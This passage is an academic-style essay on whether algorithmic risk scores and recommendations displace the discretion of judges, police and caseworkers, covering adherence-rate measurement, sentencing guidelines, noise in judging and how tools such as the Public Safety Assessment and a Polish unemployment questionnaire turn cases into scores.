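# Professional judgment and algorithmic recommendations: whether discretion is displaced and when decision makers depart from the advice

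## Discretion, professional judgment and algorithmic recommendations

Many judges, police officers, caseworkers and doctors now have a computed assessment in front of them when they make decisions about people. It usually includes a risk score, a number that estimates from recorded facts how likely an outcome is, such as a defendant missing a court date or a patient returning to hospital. The score often comes with a recommendation, which is an explicit proposal to act in a certain way, such as releasing the defendant without bail. A rule, such as a cut-off, turns the score into the recommendation. In most of these settings, a person still makes the final decision and signs it.

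Scholars disagree about how much that signature means. Some argue that standardised data have replaced trained judgment and that hardly anyone dares to go against the computed result. Others answer that many decisions about people cannot be reduced to code, so judgment survives whatever the software recommends. Both claims are at least partly about behaviour, and researchers have now counted a fair amount of it, but the counts are easy to misread without some definitions.

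### Officials who make policy

Discretion is the authority to choose among several permitted decisions. The best-known account of it in public services is *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980). Lipsky gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in how they do their jobs, including teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and health workers.

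He argued that these workers make policy. A legislature writes the criminal law, but a police officer decides whom to arrest and a judge decides who gets a suspended sentence. Thousands of such choices determine what the agency does in practice, whatever its written rules. In one of his examples, prison guards file damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", which requires them to judge whether a look is insolent.

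More rules do not necessarily mean less discretion. Welfare regulations in Lipsky's day were so long, and changed so often, that staff could follow only the basic ones. Statutes covered police work in such detail that officers had to enforce them selectively. Lipsky also thought of discretion as a matter of degree. The same officer has little when processing gun permits and a lot when on patrol.

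Lipsky did not assume that people use discretion well, which matters to anyone who regrets its loss to a formula. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under pressure from the federal housing department, adopted a rule meant to racially integrate its housing projects. Applicants would get offers only from the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios, and anyone who turned those down went to the bottom of the list. Many employees wanted to keep favouring their traditional clientele, elderly poor whites, and found ways round the rule. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and interpreted the exceptions very generously. Files also went missing, and some were found sooner than others.

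Lipsky attributed reformers' repeated failure to eliminate discretion mostly to the work itself. Some situations are too complicated for instructions, and no officer can carry a manual for every hostile encounter. Others call for a response to the particular person, and the observation and judgment they require are "not reducible to programmed formats". Less flatteringly, he added that discretion also persists because it supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being. These reasons bear more directly on proposals to replace officials with a programme than on officials who keep their jobs and are given a number to consider.

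### Room to choose, and the reasoning that fills it

Professional judgment is a trained person's assessment of a particular case, drawing on experience that nobody has fully written down as rules. People often call this "discretion" too, which causes confusion. In *Professional Discretion and Accountability in the Welfare State*, Molander, Grimen and Eriksen (2012) separated a structural sense of discretion, an area within which someone may judge and decide, from an epistemic sense, a way of reasoning. Here, "discretion" has the structural sense. The epistemic sense is close to professional judgment.

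Discretion and professional judgment can change separately. Larsson and Jacobsson (2013), in *Discretion in the “Backyard of Law”*, studied the Swedish agency that decides whether people with hopeless debts may have them written off. They interviewed 29 managers and staff, observed the work for about three weeks and collected 60 case files. The statute asked whether the debtor was "qualifiedly insolvent" and whether relief was reasonable in the circumstances, and some officers compared the statute to an amoeba. The agency then reduced officers' discretion by issuing internal positions that fixed many of the numbers, such as how much to allow for medical and travel costs. Officers still had to make an overall assessment of each case. They disagreed about how much freedom this left them, and some conceded that the same application could get different answers from different officers.

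So formal rules removed some discretion but left a good deal of judgment in place. The interviews date from 2010 and 2011, when the agency was only piloting a computer system to control and audit the work, so the study does not cover the system's later effects. Bovens and Zouridis suggested in 2002 that such software turns street-level bureaucrats into "screen-level" ones.

The opposite case, in which a judge has full legal authority to ignore a recommendation but copies it every time, matters more for algorithms. She still has discretion, but her judgment no longer affects her decisions. Displacement is the loss of professional judgment's influence on decisions, whether or not a person still signs them. A statute that leaves the final decision to a person does not by itself prevent it.

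### From no algorithm to an automatic decision

"Using an algorithm" covers several quite different arrangements. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, sorts them into four settings, in order of how much the outcome depends on the algorithm:

- The person decides with no algorithmic information at all.
- The person sees a prediction, with no advice on what to do about it.
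- The person sees a prediction and a recommendation.
- A rule based on the algorithm fixes the outcome, and nobody exercises discretion.

Most of the trouble comes from treating a prediction and a recommendation as the same thing. Suppose a tool puts a defendant's chance of missing court at 20 per cent. Whether that leads to a recommendation of release or money bail depends on how many missed hearings a court will accept to keep one more person out of jail. Someone has to choose that number because no dataset contains it, and two counties with identical predictions can choose differently. Albright calls this step a normative mapping from predictions to actions.

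Bail judges in Kentucky already had access to risk predictions when, in June 2011, the state added a recommendation against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The state did not change how risk was calculated.

Albright points out that research showing algorithms can outperform people compares the two ends of the list, a person with no algorithm and an algorithm with no person. Most courts that use these tools fall in between. Legal language also does little to distinguish these arrangements. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress, defines an automated decision-making system as a computational process that makes a decision or "facilitates human decision making", which covers every item on the list except the first.

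### Short sums more than big data

The phrase "big data" is common in this debate but mostly misleading for courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the largely American research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that most instruments in use rely on older actuarial statistics. Few use machine learning, in which a computer fits many candidate formulas to past data and keeps the one with the smallest errors.

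The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 US counties use before trial, adds up whole-number weights on nine risk factors. The designers got the weights from a regression on 750,000 past observations, then rounded the odds ratios (how much each factor multiplies the odds of the bad outcome) to the nearest integer to make scoring easier. The weights were set long before the hearing, and the judge receives a total that a clerk could add up by hand.

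COMPAS, a commercial instrument, is harder to classify because its maker publishes little about how it works. Albright describes it as a black-box machine learning model with hundreds of inputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it from the outside, which suggest that its formula is close to a linear sum. Neither description is certain, though the reconstructions do provide some evidence about the formula. The formula could be simple even if it has hundreds of inputs.

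The clear exception that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find was Pennsylvania's parole board, which used a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They suggest that machine learning is rare in criminal risk assessment because it helps most with rich data such as images, sound or text, while these assessments usually use a handful of facts: age, past convictions, pending charges and employment.

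A judge who knows the nine factors and their weights can work out why a PSA score is high, so opacity is a weaker objection to the PSA than to a neural network. Narrowness is a stronger objection, because the nine factors leave out nearly everything said at the hearing.

### What goes into a prediction

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a notation that keeps these things apart. Call the recorded facts about a case $X$. Call the outcome that everybody is trying to predict $Y$, for instance whether the defendant fails to appear. The algorithm's prediction is then a function of the record alone:

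$$\hat{Y}_M = f(X)$$

A human being at the hearing has more to go on, for better and worse:

$$\hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$$

$U$ is private information, meaning facts about the case that the decision maker can see but the algorithm never receives. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise from cues that catch the attention but predict little or nothing, such as demeanour, or from the judge's own fatigue. The functions $f$ and $g$ also differ, because a formula, unlike a person, treats the same record the same way every time.

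Their examples show how hard it is to separate information from noise. Remorse counts as information and demeanour as noise, yet a judge mostly reads remorse from demeanour. Whether a cue is informative is an empirical question, and the person relying on the cue is badly placed to answer it. Much of the disagreement about professional judgment is about how much of what professionals notice is $U$ and how much is $\varepsilon$.

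With the notation in hand, three questions come apart that people often run together.

*Does the algorithm predict well?* To answer this, we compare $\hat{Y}_M$ with $Y$. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for a tool that does no better than guessing and 1 for one that ranks everybody perfectly. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite covered six pretrial tools and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, which means the tools predicted better than guessing but far from perfectly.

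*Does the algorithm predict better than people?* Answering this means comparing $\hat{Y}_M$ with $\hat{Y}_H$, which is much harder because judges announce decisions rather than predictions, and a decision may also reflect retribution or deterrence. It is also impossible to observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court.

*What do people do when they are given the algorithm's advice?* Answering this question requires comparing the decisions people make alone with those they make when they have the advice. Only this question bears directly on whether the advice displaces discretion.

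Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A tool can predict fairly well and still do worse than an experienced judge. It can also do better than the judge but have no effect on decisions because the judge ignores it. And a poor tool can displace good judgment if people defer to it. A tool's AUC is therefore not evidence of whether decision makers still exercise discretion.

### What an adherence rate leaves out

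On the third question, researchers most often report the adherence rate, the share of decisions that match the recommendation. The rest are departures, which many studies call overrides. An adherence rate of 95 per cent does not by itself show that the algorithm is deciding.

That doesn't follow. Imagine an officer who handles 100 cases. Working alone, she would have reached the same result as the score in 85 of them. Once the score is on her screen she accepts it in 95. Assume that she never moves away from it. Then the score changed 10 decisions, far fewer than the 95 that match it. But she had only 15 disagreements to begin with, and 10 of them have gone, which is two thirds. If $a_0$ is the rate of agreement without the advice and $a_1$ the rate with it, the share of disagreements that disappeared is

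$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0} = \frac{0.95 - 0.85}{1 - 0.85} \approx 0.67$$

Both descriptions are correct. "The score changed one decision in ten" sounds mild, and "she gave up two thirds of her disagreements" sounds alarming.

A colleague who would have agreed with the score in 95 cases without seeing it also has an adherence rate of 95 per cent, but the score changed none of his decisions. A third officer agrees in 40 cases without the score and in 70 with it. She has the lowest adherence rate of the three and so looks the most independent, yet the score changed 30 of her decisions. The adherence rate is $a_1$, and we can infer very little about displacement from it without $a_0$.

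Laboratory researchers have also concluded that measuring reliance requires knowing the person's judgment before the advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, object that much earlier work looked only at the final, assisted decision, which cannot distinguish reliance from an outcome that would have happened anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) goes further and excludes every case in which the person's first answer already matched the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes access to the person's own prediction before the advice arrives.

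The usual laboratory remedy is to have participants give an answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. Casolin and colleagues describe two measures that this design makes possible: how often people switch when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both measures require a known right answer. Asking for an answer before showing the advice may also change behaviour, since someone who has just committed to an answer has a reason to stick to it.

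Courts rarely record a judge's first thoughts, so field researchers need another way to estimate $a_0$. The cleanest is to show the recommendation in a random subset of cases and withhold it in the rest. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge chooses between cash bail and release on a signature. The judge's decision matched the PSA-based recommendation in 69.9 per cent of the 943 cases where it was withheld and 75.5 per cent of the 948 where it was shown, a difference of about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). By the formula above, seeing the recommendation removed a little under a fifth of the disagreements, compared with two thirds for the invented officer.

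Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who had the recommendation followed it in 70 per cent of cases. In the table that Ben-Michael and colleagues published, however, 70 per cent is how often judges' decisions matched the recommendation when they did not have it.

An average adherence rate can also hide which advice people follow. The judge who saw the recommendation agreed in 543 of 613 cases (89 per cent) when it was release on a signature, but in 173 of 335 (about 52 per cent) when it was cash bail. A county whose tool recommended release more often would report higher adherence even if its judges responded to each type of recommendation in the same way.

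Randomisation reveals only the net effect of advice on adherence. If the advice led people to change 12 decisions to match it and 2 to depart from it, the adherence rate would rise by the same amount as if they had changed 10 to match it and none to depart from it. People do move in both directions. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person.

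We also can't tell from the count what the officer's first judgment was based on in the 10 cases where she changed her mind. She may have been relying on something true about the person that was missing from the record, or she may have been tired. Both count as displacement because her judgment lost influence, but only the first is a loss to the person whose case it was.

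## The argument that objectified data undermine discretion

An officer who drops her first judgment when she sees a score may have been right about something the record left out. Several criminologists and legal scholars argue that criminal justice now routinely loses such knowledge, even where no rule obliges anyone to follow the score. In their view, once courts and police forces accept standardised data as knowledge, an official may still decide against the score but has little to point to when asked why.

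Aleš Završnik, a criminologist in Ljubljana, has taken this argument furthest. In *Algorithmic justice* (2021), he describes big data, algorithms and machine learning as "abolishing subjectivity and case-specific narratives" in criminal justice. A case-specific narrative is an account of how a particular person came to do a particular thing. This part of his argument matters here because judges and caseworkers exercise their judgment on such narratives. In *Algorithmic Surveillance* (2017), he had already used the word "algorcracy", the rule of the algorithm, for what he thought democracy and the rule of law were turning into. That claim is much broader than one about judges' discretion, and most of it is outside the scope of this section.

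### From narrative to database

Završnik (2018), in *A.I. and Criminal Justice*, argued that the change began before machine learning and came in two moves. Courts went from narrative to database, a move he credits the Oslo criminologist Katja Franko Aas with describing in 2004, and they are now going from database to automated justice. He argued that in the process the database becomes the knowledge relevant to crime, and algorithms become the proper way to reason about it. He also pointed to new vocabulary. Security agencies speak of a "person of interest" where criminal procedure has suspects, accused persons and convicts. The law spells out a suspect's rights, but criminal procedure has no such list for a person of interest.

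*Sentencing in the Age of Information* (Aas, 2005) groups together sentencing guidelines, risk assessment instruments, and computerised systems that judges use to look up past sentences. Aas argued that all three have "Macintosh traits", meaning that they offer pre-programmed answers. One chapter is called "The End of 'Delinquent With a Soul'", but her earlier prediction was more guarded than that title. *Digitized Criminal Justice* (Rochow, 2022), a review of this literature, reports her as predicting that the binary language of databases might replace human judgment as one of the things that hold the penal system together.

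A database can keep the facts of a case but lose the narrative that connects them. Suppose a report says that a man lost his job, fell behind with the rent, and took his employer's van because he meant to sell it before the bailiffs came. A form can record that he was unemployed, was in arrears and stole a vehicle, but not how these facts are connected. Another man who took the van first and lost his job because of it could have the same three boxes ticked. Adding more boxes does not help much, because the form already contains every fact and lacks only the connection between them.

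The legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy calls this sort of knowledge "data-behaviourism". *The Ghost in the Legal Machine*, an essay that builds on her work, quotes her definition of the term as producing knowledge about future events "without considering the subject's psychological motivations, speeches or narratives". According to the essay, people can act on such knowledge even when it is inaccurate. An advertiser who bids for space on a web page in a few milliseconds needs a profile of the reader that is cheap and roughly right, and loses little when it is wrong. Problems arise when lenders or courts adopt the same technique and tolerate the same amount of error. The data are also "objectified", meaning that people take them for knowledge discovered *from* the digital world and forget that somebody constructed them as knowledge *about* it.

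Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, applies this argument to defendants. She argues that the reasons a particular person might not reoffend come to matter less than the statistical features he shares with people who did. In her example, 99 per cent of a concert audience got in without a ticket. You bought one, but the state prosecutes you anyway because, statistically, you probably didn't. The statistic may be accurate, but the problem is that your decision to pay made no difference to what happened to you, and people who learn this have less reason to buy tickets.

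That example shows that "subjectivity" can mean the defendant's (his motives, his account of himself) or the official's (her reading of him). Rouvroy and Geddes write mainly about the defendant's, but discretion belongs to the official, and one can be lost without the other. A judge bound by a mandatory minimum sentence, for instance, can listen to the defendant's whole story and still be unable to go below the minimum. The argument therefore needs a further claim, about whose word an institution believes, to show that losing the defendant's narrative also means losing the official's judgment.

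### Whose word an institution believes

A knowledge regime is a set of shared practices that determines what an institution counts as valid knowledge and whose knowledge counts. The idea comes from the philosopher Michel Foucault's work on "regimes of truth". Jarke, Prietl and colleagues apply it to software in *Algorithmic Regimes*. They argue that algorithms have become a central technology for producing and evaluating knowledge, perhaps the central one, and that this has made people less central to the process. They also see a benefit, since citizens can use data to contest official accounts.

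In court, for example, a probation officer with twenty years' experience might tell the judge that a man has changed, even though his risk score is high. Someone will then have to explain away either the officer's judgment or the score. If everyone in the room assumes that the officer must do the explaining, they are working in a system that gives the score more weight than the officer's judgment.

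Courts have changed regimes before. Geddes recounts that trials in premodern societies depended on the standing and reputation of the accused, which his neighbours could describe, and nobody inquired into his state of mind. Courts later became interested in intentions, under the influence of Enlightenment ideas about agency and then of psychology and psychiatry, and also because people were moving to cities, where neighbours no longer knew anyone's character. The case-specific narrative is therefore also the product of one regime, and a fairly recent one. Geddes warns against nostalgia for it and does not call for a ban on algorithms in court.

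In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter gave an influential explanation of why numbers displace judgment. He described quantification as a way of "making decisions without seeming to decide" and argued that officials turn to it when outsiders distrust them. British actuaries in the mid-nineteenth century had enough standing to tell a parliamentary committee that no fixed rule could replace a skilled actuary's judgment in valuing an insurance company, even though calculation was their profession. American army engineers, who had to defend their dams and harbours against railways, power companies and rival agencies, developed elaborate cost-benefit analysis instead.

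In Porter's cases, experts adopted numbers as a defence when they were already losing an argument about whether they could be trusted. This is largely the reverse of the view he is often cited to support, that numbers drive out judgment. If he is right, the same score should have very different effects depending on who uses it. A junior caseworker whose last mistake was in the newspapers can't ignore it as safely as a judge with life tenure can. Završnik's claim, by contrast, is about criminal justice in general.

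Geddes adds reasons why decision makers may defer to computed predictions in particular. The people who sell these predictions present personal data as a raw material, which hides the choices that went into recording it, and present the resulting patterns as politically neutral truths. They also call the prediction "personalised", although it comes from other people's behaviour and nobody has asked the person anything. A bare statistic about a neighbourhood isn't presented in these ways, so a judge may discount it and defer to a score that rests on much the same information.

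### The argument step by step

Put together, the argument looks like this:

1. Decisions about people come to rest on standardised records.
2. What nobody has recorded stops counting as knowledge.
3. The computed result has an authority that a person's experience lacks.
4. So the official keeps the power to decide but loses the grounds for using it.

How far decisions rest on standardised records is an empirical question. Researchers could compare people whose recorded facts are identical to see whether officials treat them differently because of something in the hearing or interview. Different treatment alone would not be enough, because fatigue also produces it. If officials often treat people differently because of the hearing or interview, the claim that decisions rest on the records is false for that institution. The debt officers Larsson and Jacobsson studied still had to make overall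 assessments, which is a small piece of evidence against the claim.

The claim that unrecorded facts stop counting as knowledge is partly empirical, but it can easily become true by definition. If "knowledge" means whatever the institution keeps in its database, no observation could contradict the claim. Researchers could test it by examining what reasons officials write down when they depart from a recommendation, and whether anyone accepts those reasons. If judges regularly cite a defendant's remorse or a sister's offer of a spare room, and appeal courts and supervisors let those reasons stand, then unrecorded facts still count as knowledge.

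The claim about authority is the easiest of the three to test. A researcher can give some officials an assessment labelled as a computer's and give others the same assessment labelled as an experienced colleague's. If officials follow the colleague's assessment at least as often as the computer's, the claim fails. An adherence rate cannot test this claim because it doesn't compare the computer with anyone.

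The conclusion is an inference, and it follows only if officials use their discretion solely on grounds that their institution recognises. Lipsky's housing clerks in Boston had no such grounds for getting round the desegregation rule, but this did little to stop them.

"Loses the grounds" can also mean two things. The official may no longer have a view of her own, because she has stopped looking for anything beyond the record, or she may have a view that she can't defend to anyone else. Strictly speaking, only the first is displacement. The second leads to displacement if she gives in because she expects to have to defend herself. How often that happens depends on who reviews her work and how they treat people who turn out to be wrong.

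One part of the argument cannot be settled by any of these tests. Geddes objects that a prediction treats a defendant as "determined rather than free", a phrase she takes from earlier writers. This is a moral claim about what courts owe to people, so evidence that judges often overrule scores, or that the scores are accurate, would not refute it.

These texts seldom test their claims. *The Ghost in the Legal Machine* describes itself as a conceptual paper and calls for ethnographic research to check its conclusions. Rochow found that research on digital tools in criminal justice is mostly critical and pessimistic about their consequences, and that researchers show much less interest in why agencies adopt them, beyond the usual explanation that agencies want to be efficient. Agreement among so many of these scholars is therefore weak evidence that displacement is happening. They have usefully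 described how it could happen, but researchers still need to test whether it does.

### Charts and points before big data

Critics can reply that none of this is new. Geddes describes how life insurers at the turn of the twentieth century had clerks start from an applicant's height and weight and add or subtract points for factors such as family history, so that the insurers no longer needed a doctor to examine him. The first parole prediction tool, from 1927, used 21 factors, including the nationality or race of the prisoner's father.

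The best example is the US Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which came into force in 1987 as a 329-page manual. Its core was a table that gave a range of months for each combination of offence seriousness and criminal history. Judges were ordinarily supposed to disregard the defendant's age, education, employment record and family ties. Roger Miner, a federal appeal judge, wrote in 1992 that he did not see why "the human factor in sentencing should be replaced by a chart". Miner was objecting to a printed table, but his complaint is more or less the same as Završnik's.

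So it is a mistake to blame big data for the move away from narrative, but this weakens the overall argument less than it seems to. Aas grouped guidelines with risk instruments from the start, and Završnik places the database before automated justice. Both can reply that the guidelines are their best evidence, because a commission decided which facts about a person would count, and sitting judges found that things they had always considered relevant no longer were.

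Many of the judges resisted the guidelines openly at first, and about 200 declared them unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld the system in 1989. After that, many quietly adjusted the numbers until the chart gave a sentence they could accept. One judge said in an anonymous survey that the guidelines had "made charlatans and dissemblers of us all".

This fits half of the argument very well, because these judges could no longer give their real reasons once those reasons were no longer accepted as valid. It fits the other half badly, because their judgment still influenced the sentences, which is why they had to disguise it. Anyone who read only the official record would have concluded that the chart determined the sentences.

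The early statistics need the same caution. In a sample of 2,258 cases from the first years, the US Sentencing Commission found 82.3 per cent of sentences inside the prescribed range. But the commission had built the ranges largely from past practice, using about 10,500 earlier case files, so many judges would have chosen sentences within them anyway. A table of average past sentences reflects a great deal of judicial discretion, but little of it belongs to the judge who has to use the table.

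The commission also classified sentences as "compliant" or "non-compliant". Judges were furious about these terms and the commission dropped them, but the practice of counting "departures" continued. This practice measures a judge's opinion by its distance from the recommended result. Studies of algorithmic advice have adopted both the term "departure" and the use of the recommendation as the baseline.

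A modern score differs from the guidelines' chart in two ways. The guidelines were public and lawyers could argue about every line, whereas lawyers can see little of how a commercial instrument such as COMPAS works. This is the best answer available to anyone who thinks that algorithms have made matters worse, though it does not apply to instruments with published weights, such as the Public Safety Assessment. The second difference counts against the argument, because the guidelines bound judges by law and a risk score usually doesn't. The experience with the guidelines is therefore good evidence that a rule can exclude knowledge, but rather poor evidence that a number can do so by its prestige alone.

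*The Promise of Trailing-Edge Sentencing Guidelines* reports that disparities between sentences returned after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. This would be hard to explain if eighteen years of charts had left judges with no views of their own about the people in front of them, though it doesn't show that those views were good.

### Two judges, one case

Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge, thought they often weren't. In 1973 he called the powers of sentencing judges "terrifying and intolerable", and his book did much to bring about the guidelines. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made the case again in *Noise* (2021). They use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same, as when two judges would give the same offender very different sentences.

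Their main evidence about sentencing comes from a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases. All the judges agreed on whether to imprison the offender in only three cases. In one fraud case, the average prison term was 8.5 years and the longest was life. Across the study, the average sentence was 7.0 years, and two judges picked at random would have differed by 3.8 years on average on the same case.

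Kahneman and his co-authors then split the variation into parts. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others across the board. Pattern noise is what remains when we allow for that: one judge is unusually hard on fraud, and another goes easy on first offenders. The squares of the two add up. In this study, measured as standard deviations in years,

$$\underbrace{3.4^2}_{\text{all noise}} \approx \underbrace{2.4^2}_{\text{level}} + \underbrace{2.4^2}_{\text{pattern}}$$

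Pattern noise is awkward for anyone defending professional judgment. It looks exactly like the variation that judges would produce if they responded to the particular case and not just to the type of offence. But private information can't explain it here, because all 208 judges had read the same pages. The variation must have come from their values, their habits, or how their day was going.

Završnik's side can answer, with good reason, that the experiment removed what they say is valuable, since the judges saw no defendants and heard no testimony from family. The study measures how much judges disagree when they have only a standardised record, which may be a poor guide to how they do with a full hearing. Nobody can run the better experiment, comparing judges after a full hearing, because two judges hardly ever sentence the same real defendant. The 1981 figures are therefore strong evidence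 that judges disagree a lot, but much weaker evidence that what they learn at a hearing is worthless.

They can also point out that consistent decisions can still be inaccurate. *Noise* itself uses the standard equation in which the average squared error equals the squared bias plus the squared noise. Suppose judges are on average one year too harsh, with the scatter of 3.4 years found in the study. Their mean squared error is $1^2 + 3.4^2 \approx 12.6$. A formula with no scatter would do about as well if it were wrong by 3.5 years every time, since $3.5^2 \approx 12.3$. A defendant might reasonably prefer the judges, especially if the formula's errors all fell on people like him. The calculation also requires a correct sentence to compare with, and nobody has a list of those, whereas a prediction, such as whether someone will come back to court, can eventually be checked against what happened.

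The noise argument does not contradict any of the four steps, because someone can accept that data have displaced judgment and welcome the change. It is a reply to people who regret the loss of judgment, and it leaves open whether that loss has occurred.

The existence of noise also doesn't mean that a formula is the remedy. *The Promise of Trailing-Edge Sentencing Guidelines* objects to the common belief that courts must trade discretion against uniformity. It proposes a computer system that would require judges to review the sentences other judges had chosen in similar situations. The norm would emerge from these accumulated choices, and judges who strayed too far from it would have to justify themselves. The proposal is attractive, but it is very close to the sentencing information systems that Aas had already classed as pre-programmed justice. Her worry applies here too, because somebody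 has to decide which recorded facts make two cases "similar". If a judge thinks the important similarity is an unrecorded one, the system will show her the wrong cases.

### Objective evidence and a free decision

The last and most direct reply is that decision makers can still exercise discretion when the evidence is objective. A blood test is about as objective as evidence gets, yet doctors still disagree about whom to operate on. A judge can likewise accept a risk score without argument and still decide for herself how much risk justifies locking someone up.

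This is right, but the notation from the previous section shows how little discretion she may have left. Suppose the recorded facts $X$ are the only evidence anybody will accept. Then every decision she can justify has the form $d(X)$. She can choose a strict or a lenient $d$, but once she has chosen, she cannot justify releasing one man and jailing another with the same record, because no accepted evidence distinguishes them. She therefore has discretion over the policy but not over individual cases. If she also receives a recommendation, somebody else has already proposed the policy. I think this is the best reading of "keeps the power but loses the grounds", and it is a good argument.

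But the argument depends entirely on the supposition that she may rely only on $X$. If she may also use private information $U$, her decision has the form $d(X, U)$, and she can treat the two men differently and explain why. The federal guidelines came close to forbidding judges to use $U$. Judges given pretrial risk scores in the United States can still use it, because they consider the score alongside whatever they learn at the hearing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on much the same distinction in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it allowed a sentencing judge to consult a COMPAS score because the score was not the only basis for the sentence.

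For the argument to apply to courts like these, the exclusion has to happen informally, in the judge's own mind. Geddes thinks it does, citing automation bias and the pressure on overworked officials to take the quick answer. She adds that when a "high-risk" person never reoffends, the people who run the system record an error in the model, even though the outcome is good. All this is plausible, but the strength of the effect has to be measured. The recommendation's modest effect in Dane County is hard to reconcile with the idea that private information no longer counts there.

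*Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* argues that sentencing technologies subtly change the concepts people use to think about punishment. If so, officials might interpret the same facts differently, even in courts that exclude no information. For example, a judge may regard poverty as a reason for leniency, but it also predicts reoffending. Geddes reports a study in which risk information turned poverty from a mitigating factor into an aggravating one. The judges kept their discretion and knew which defendants were poor, but those who had risk information became more likely to imprison poorer defendants and less likely to imprison richer ones.

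## How a person's case becomes a score

The argument about displacement starts from the recorded facts, $X$, but people must first create that record. People choose an outcome to predict, write questions, fix the permitted answers, enter the data and set the weights. Each step leaves something out, and different people carry out the steps, often years apart. An official who accepts every computed result may therefore have shaped those results herself, while another may have to work with choices that a ministry made before hiring her.

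### Nine facts and three totals

The Public Safety Assessment is a good first example because its designers published the whole calculation. They chose to predict whether a defendant will miss a court hearing, be arrested again before trial, or be arrested for a violent offence. Courts and police already record these events, but those records only partly match what a judge worries about. A missed hearing counts the same whether the defendant left the state or mixed up two dates, and an arrest depends on where the police were looking as well as on what the person did.

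The designers then chose nine facts and gave points for them. Staff can find all nine in court and police records, so nobody has to interview the defendant. Imagine a man of 21 whom the police have arrested for shoplifting. He already has another charge pending and one conviction for a misdemeanour (a less serious offence), and he missed a hearing last year. The official scoring sheet gives him these points, with a dash where a fact doesn't count towards a total:

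| Fact | This defendant | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | 0 |
| Current charge is violent | no | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier violent convictions | none | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearings, past two years | one | 2 | 1 | – |
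| Missed hearings, longer ago | none | 0 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | no | – | 0 | – |
| **Total** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |

The table leaves out a few rules. In the totals for missing court and for violence, a defendant with both a misdemeanour and a felony conviction gets only one point for the two together. Age adds to the violence total only if the current charge is violent and the defendant is 20 or younger.

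Staff then convert the first two totals to a scale from 1 to 6. His 4 points for missing court become a 4, and his 7 points for a new arrest become a 5. The violence total only determines whether he gets a flag, which requires at least 4 points. He has fewer, so he doesn't get one.

The permitted answers are coarse. If he had missed the hearing 25 months ago instead of last year, his total for missing court would fall to 3, which still converts to a 4. His total for a new arrest would fall to 6, which converts to a 4 instead of a 5. Nobody using the sheet can take into account why he missed the hearing.

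Adding up the points loses more information. A man of 45 with a misdemeanour conviction, a violent felony conviction, a past prison sentence and two recent missed hearings gets 7 points for risk of a new arrest ($1+1+1+2+2$), the same total as the young man with an open case. A judge needs the completed sheet as well as the score to tell the two men apart.

The tool's designers made almost all the choices here, including the two-year limit and the points. Each court system that adopts the tool draws up its own list of offences that count as violent. The clerk who completes the sheet mostly looks things up. She can make mistakes, but she makes few judgments about the defendant.

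### Remorse as a yes or no

Other tools include questions that can't be answered from records alone. In the Basque Country, police officers have used a 20-item scale called the EPV-R to assess the risk that a man will seriously injure or kill his partner. The officer can answer some items from records, such as whether he has broken a restraining order. For others, the officer has to judge whether his jealousy is very intense, whether he clearly meant to cause serious injury, and whether he is cruel or contemptuous towards the woman and shows no remorse.

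Remorse was one of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's examples of private information ($U$), but the Basque algorithm does receive it, though only as an officer's yes or no. Whether a fact belongs to $U$ or to $X$ therefore depends partly on who wrote the questionnaire. The basis for the officer's answer is lost, so a judge who later reads the total can't tell whether she spent two minutes or two hours with the man, or whether she mistook his shock for indifference.

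Some of the standardised data used to calculate a score are themselves professional judgments, recorded as ticks. Two officers who interview the same couple may record different data, which limits how much a formula can reduce noise. This is also a difficulty for critics who say that standardised data replace professional judgment.

### The Polish interview

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a questionnaire of this kind with every registered unemployed person. Before that, the law gave priority to broad groups, such as the long-term unemployed, young people and single parents. About 90 per cent of the unemployed belonged to at least one of these groups, but fewer than 13 per cent got training, a subsidised job or similar help, so in practice staff chose who received it. The labour ministry wanted uniform criteria, but the job centres belonged to local government and did not take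 orders from the ministry.

The new law sorted people into three "profiles of assistance". In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska analysed the questionnaire and points that produced them. The questionnaire had 24 questions, and each preset answer earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points meaning less "employability". The software took eight answers from existing records, and a clerk entered the other 16 during an interview.

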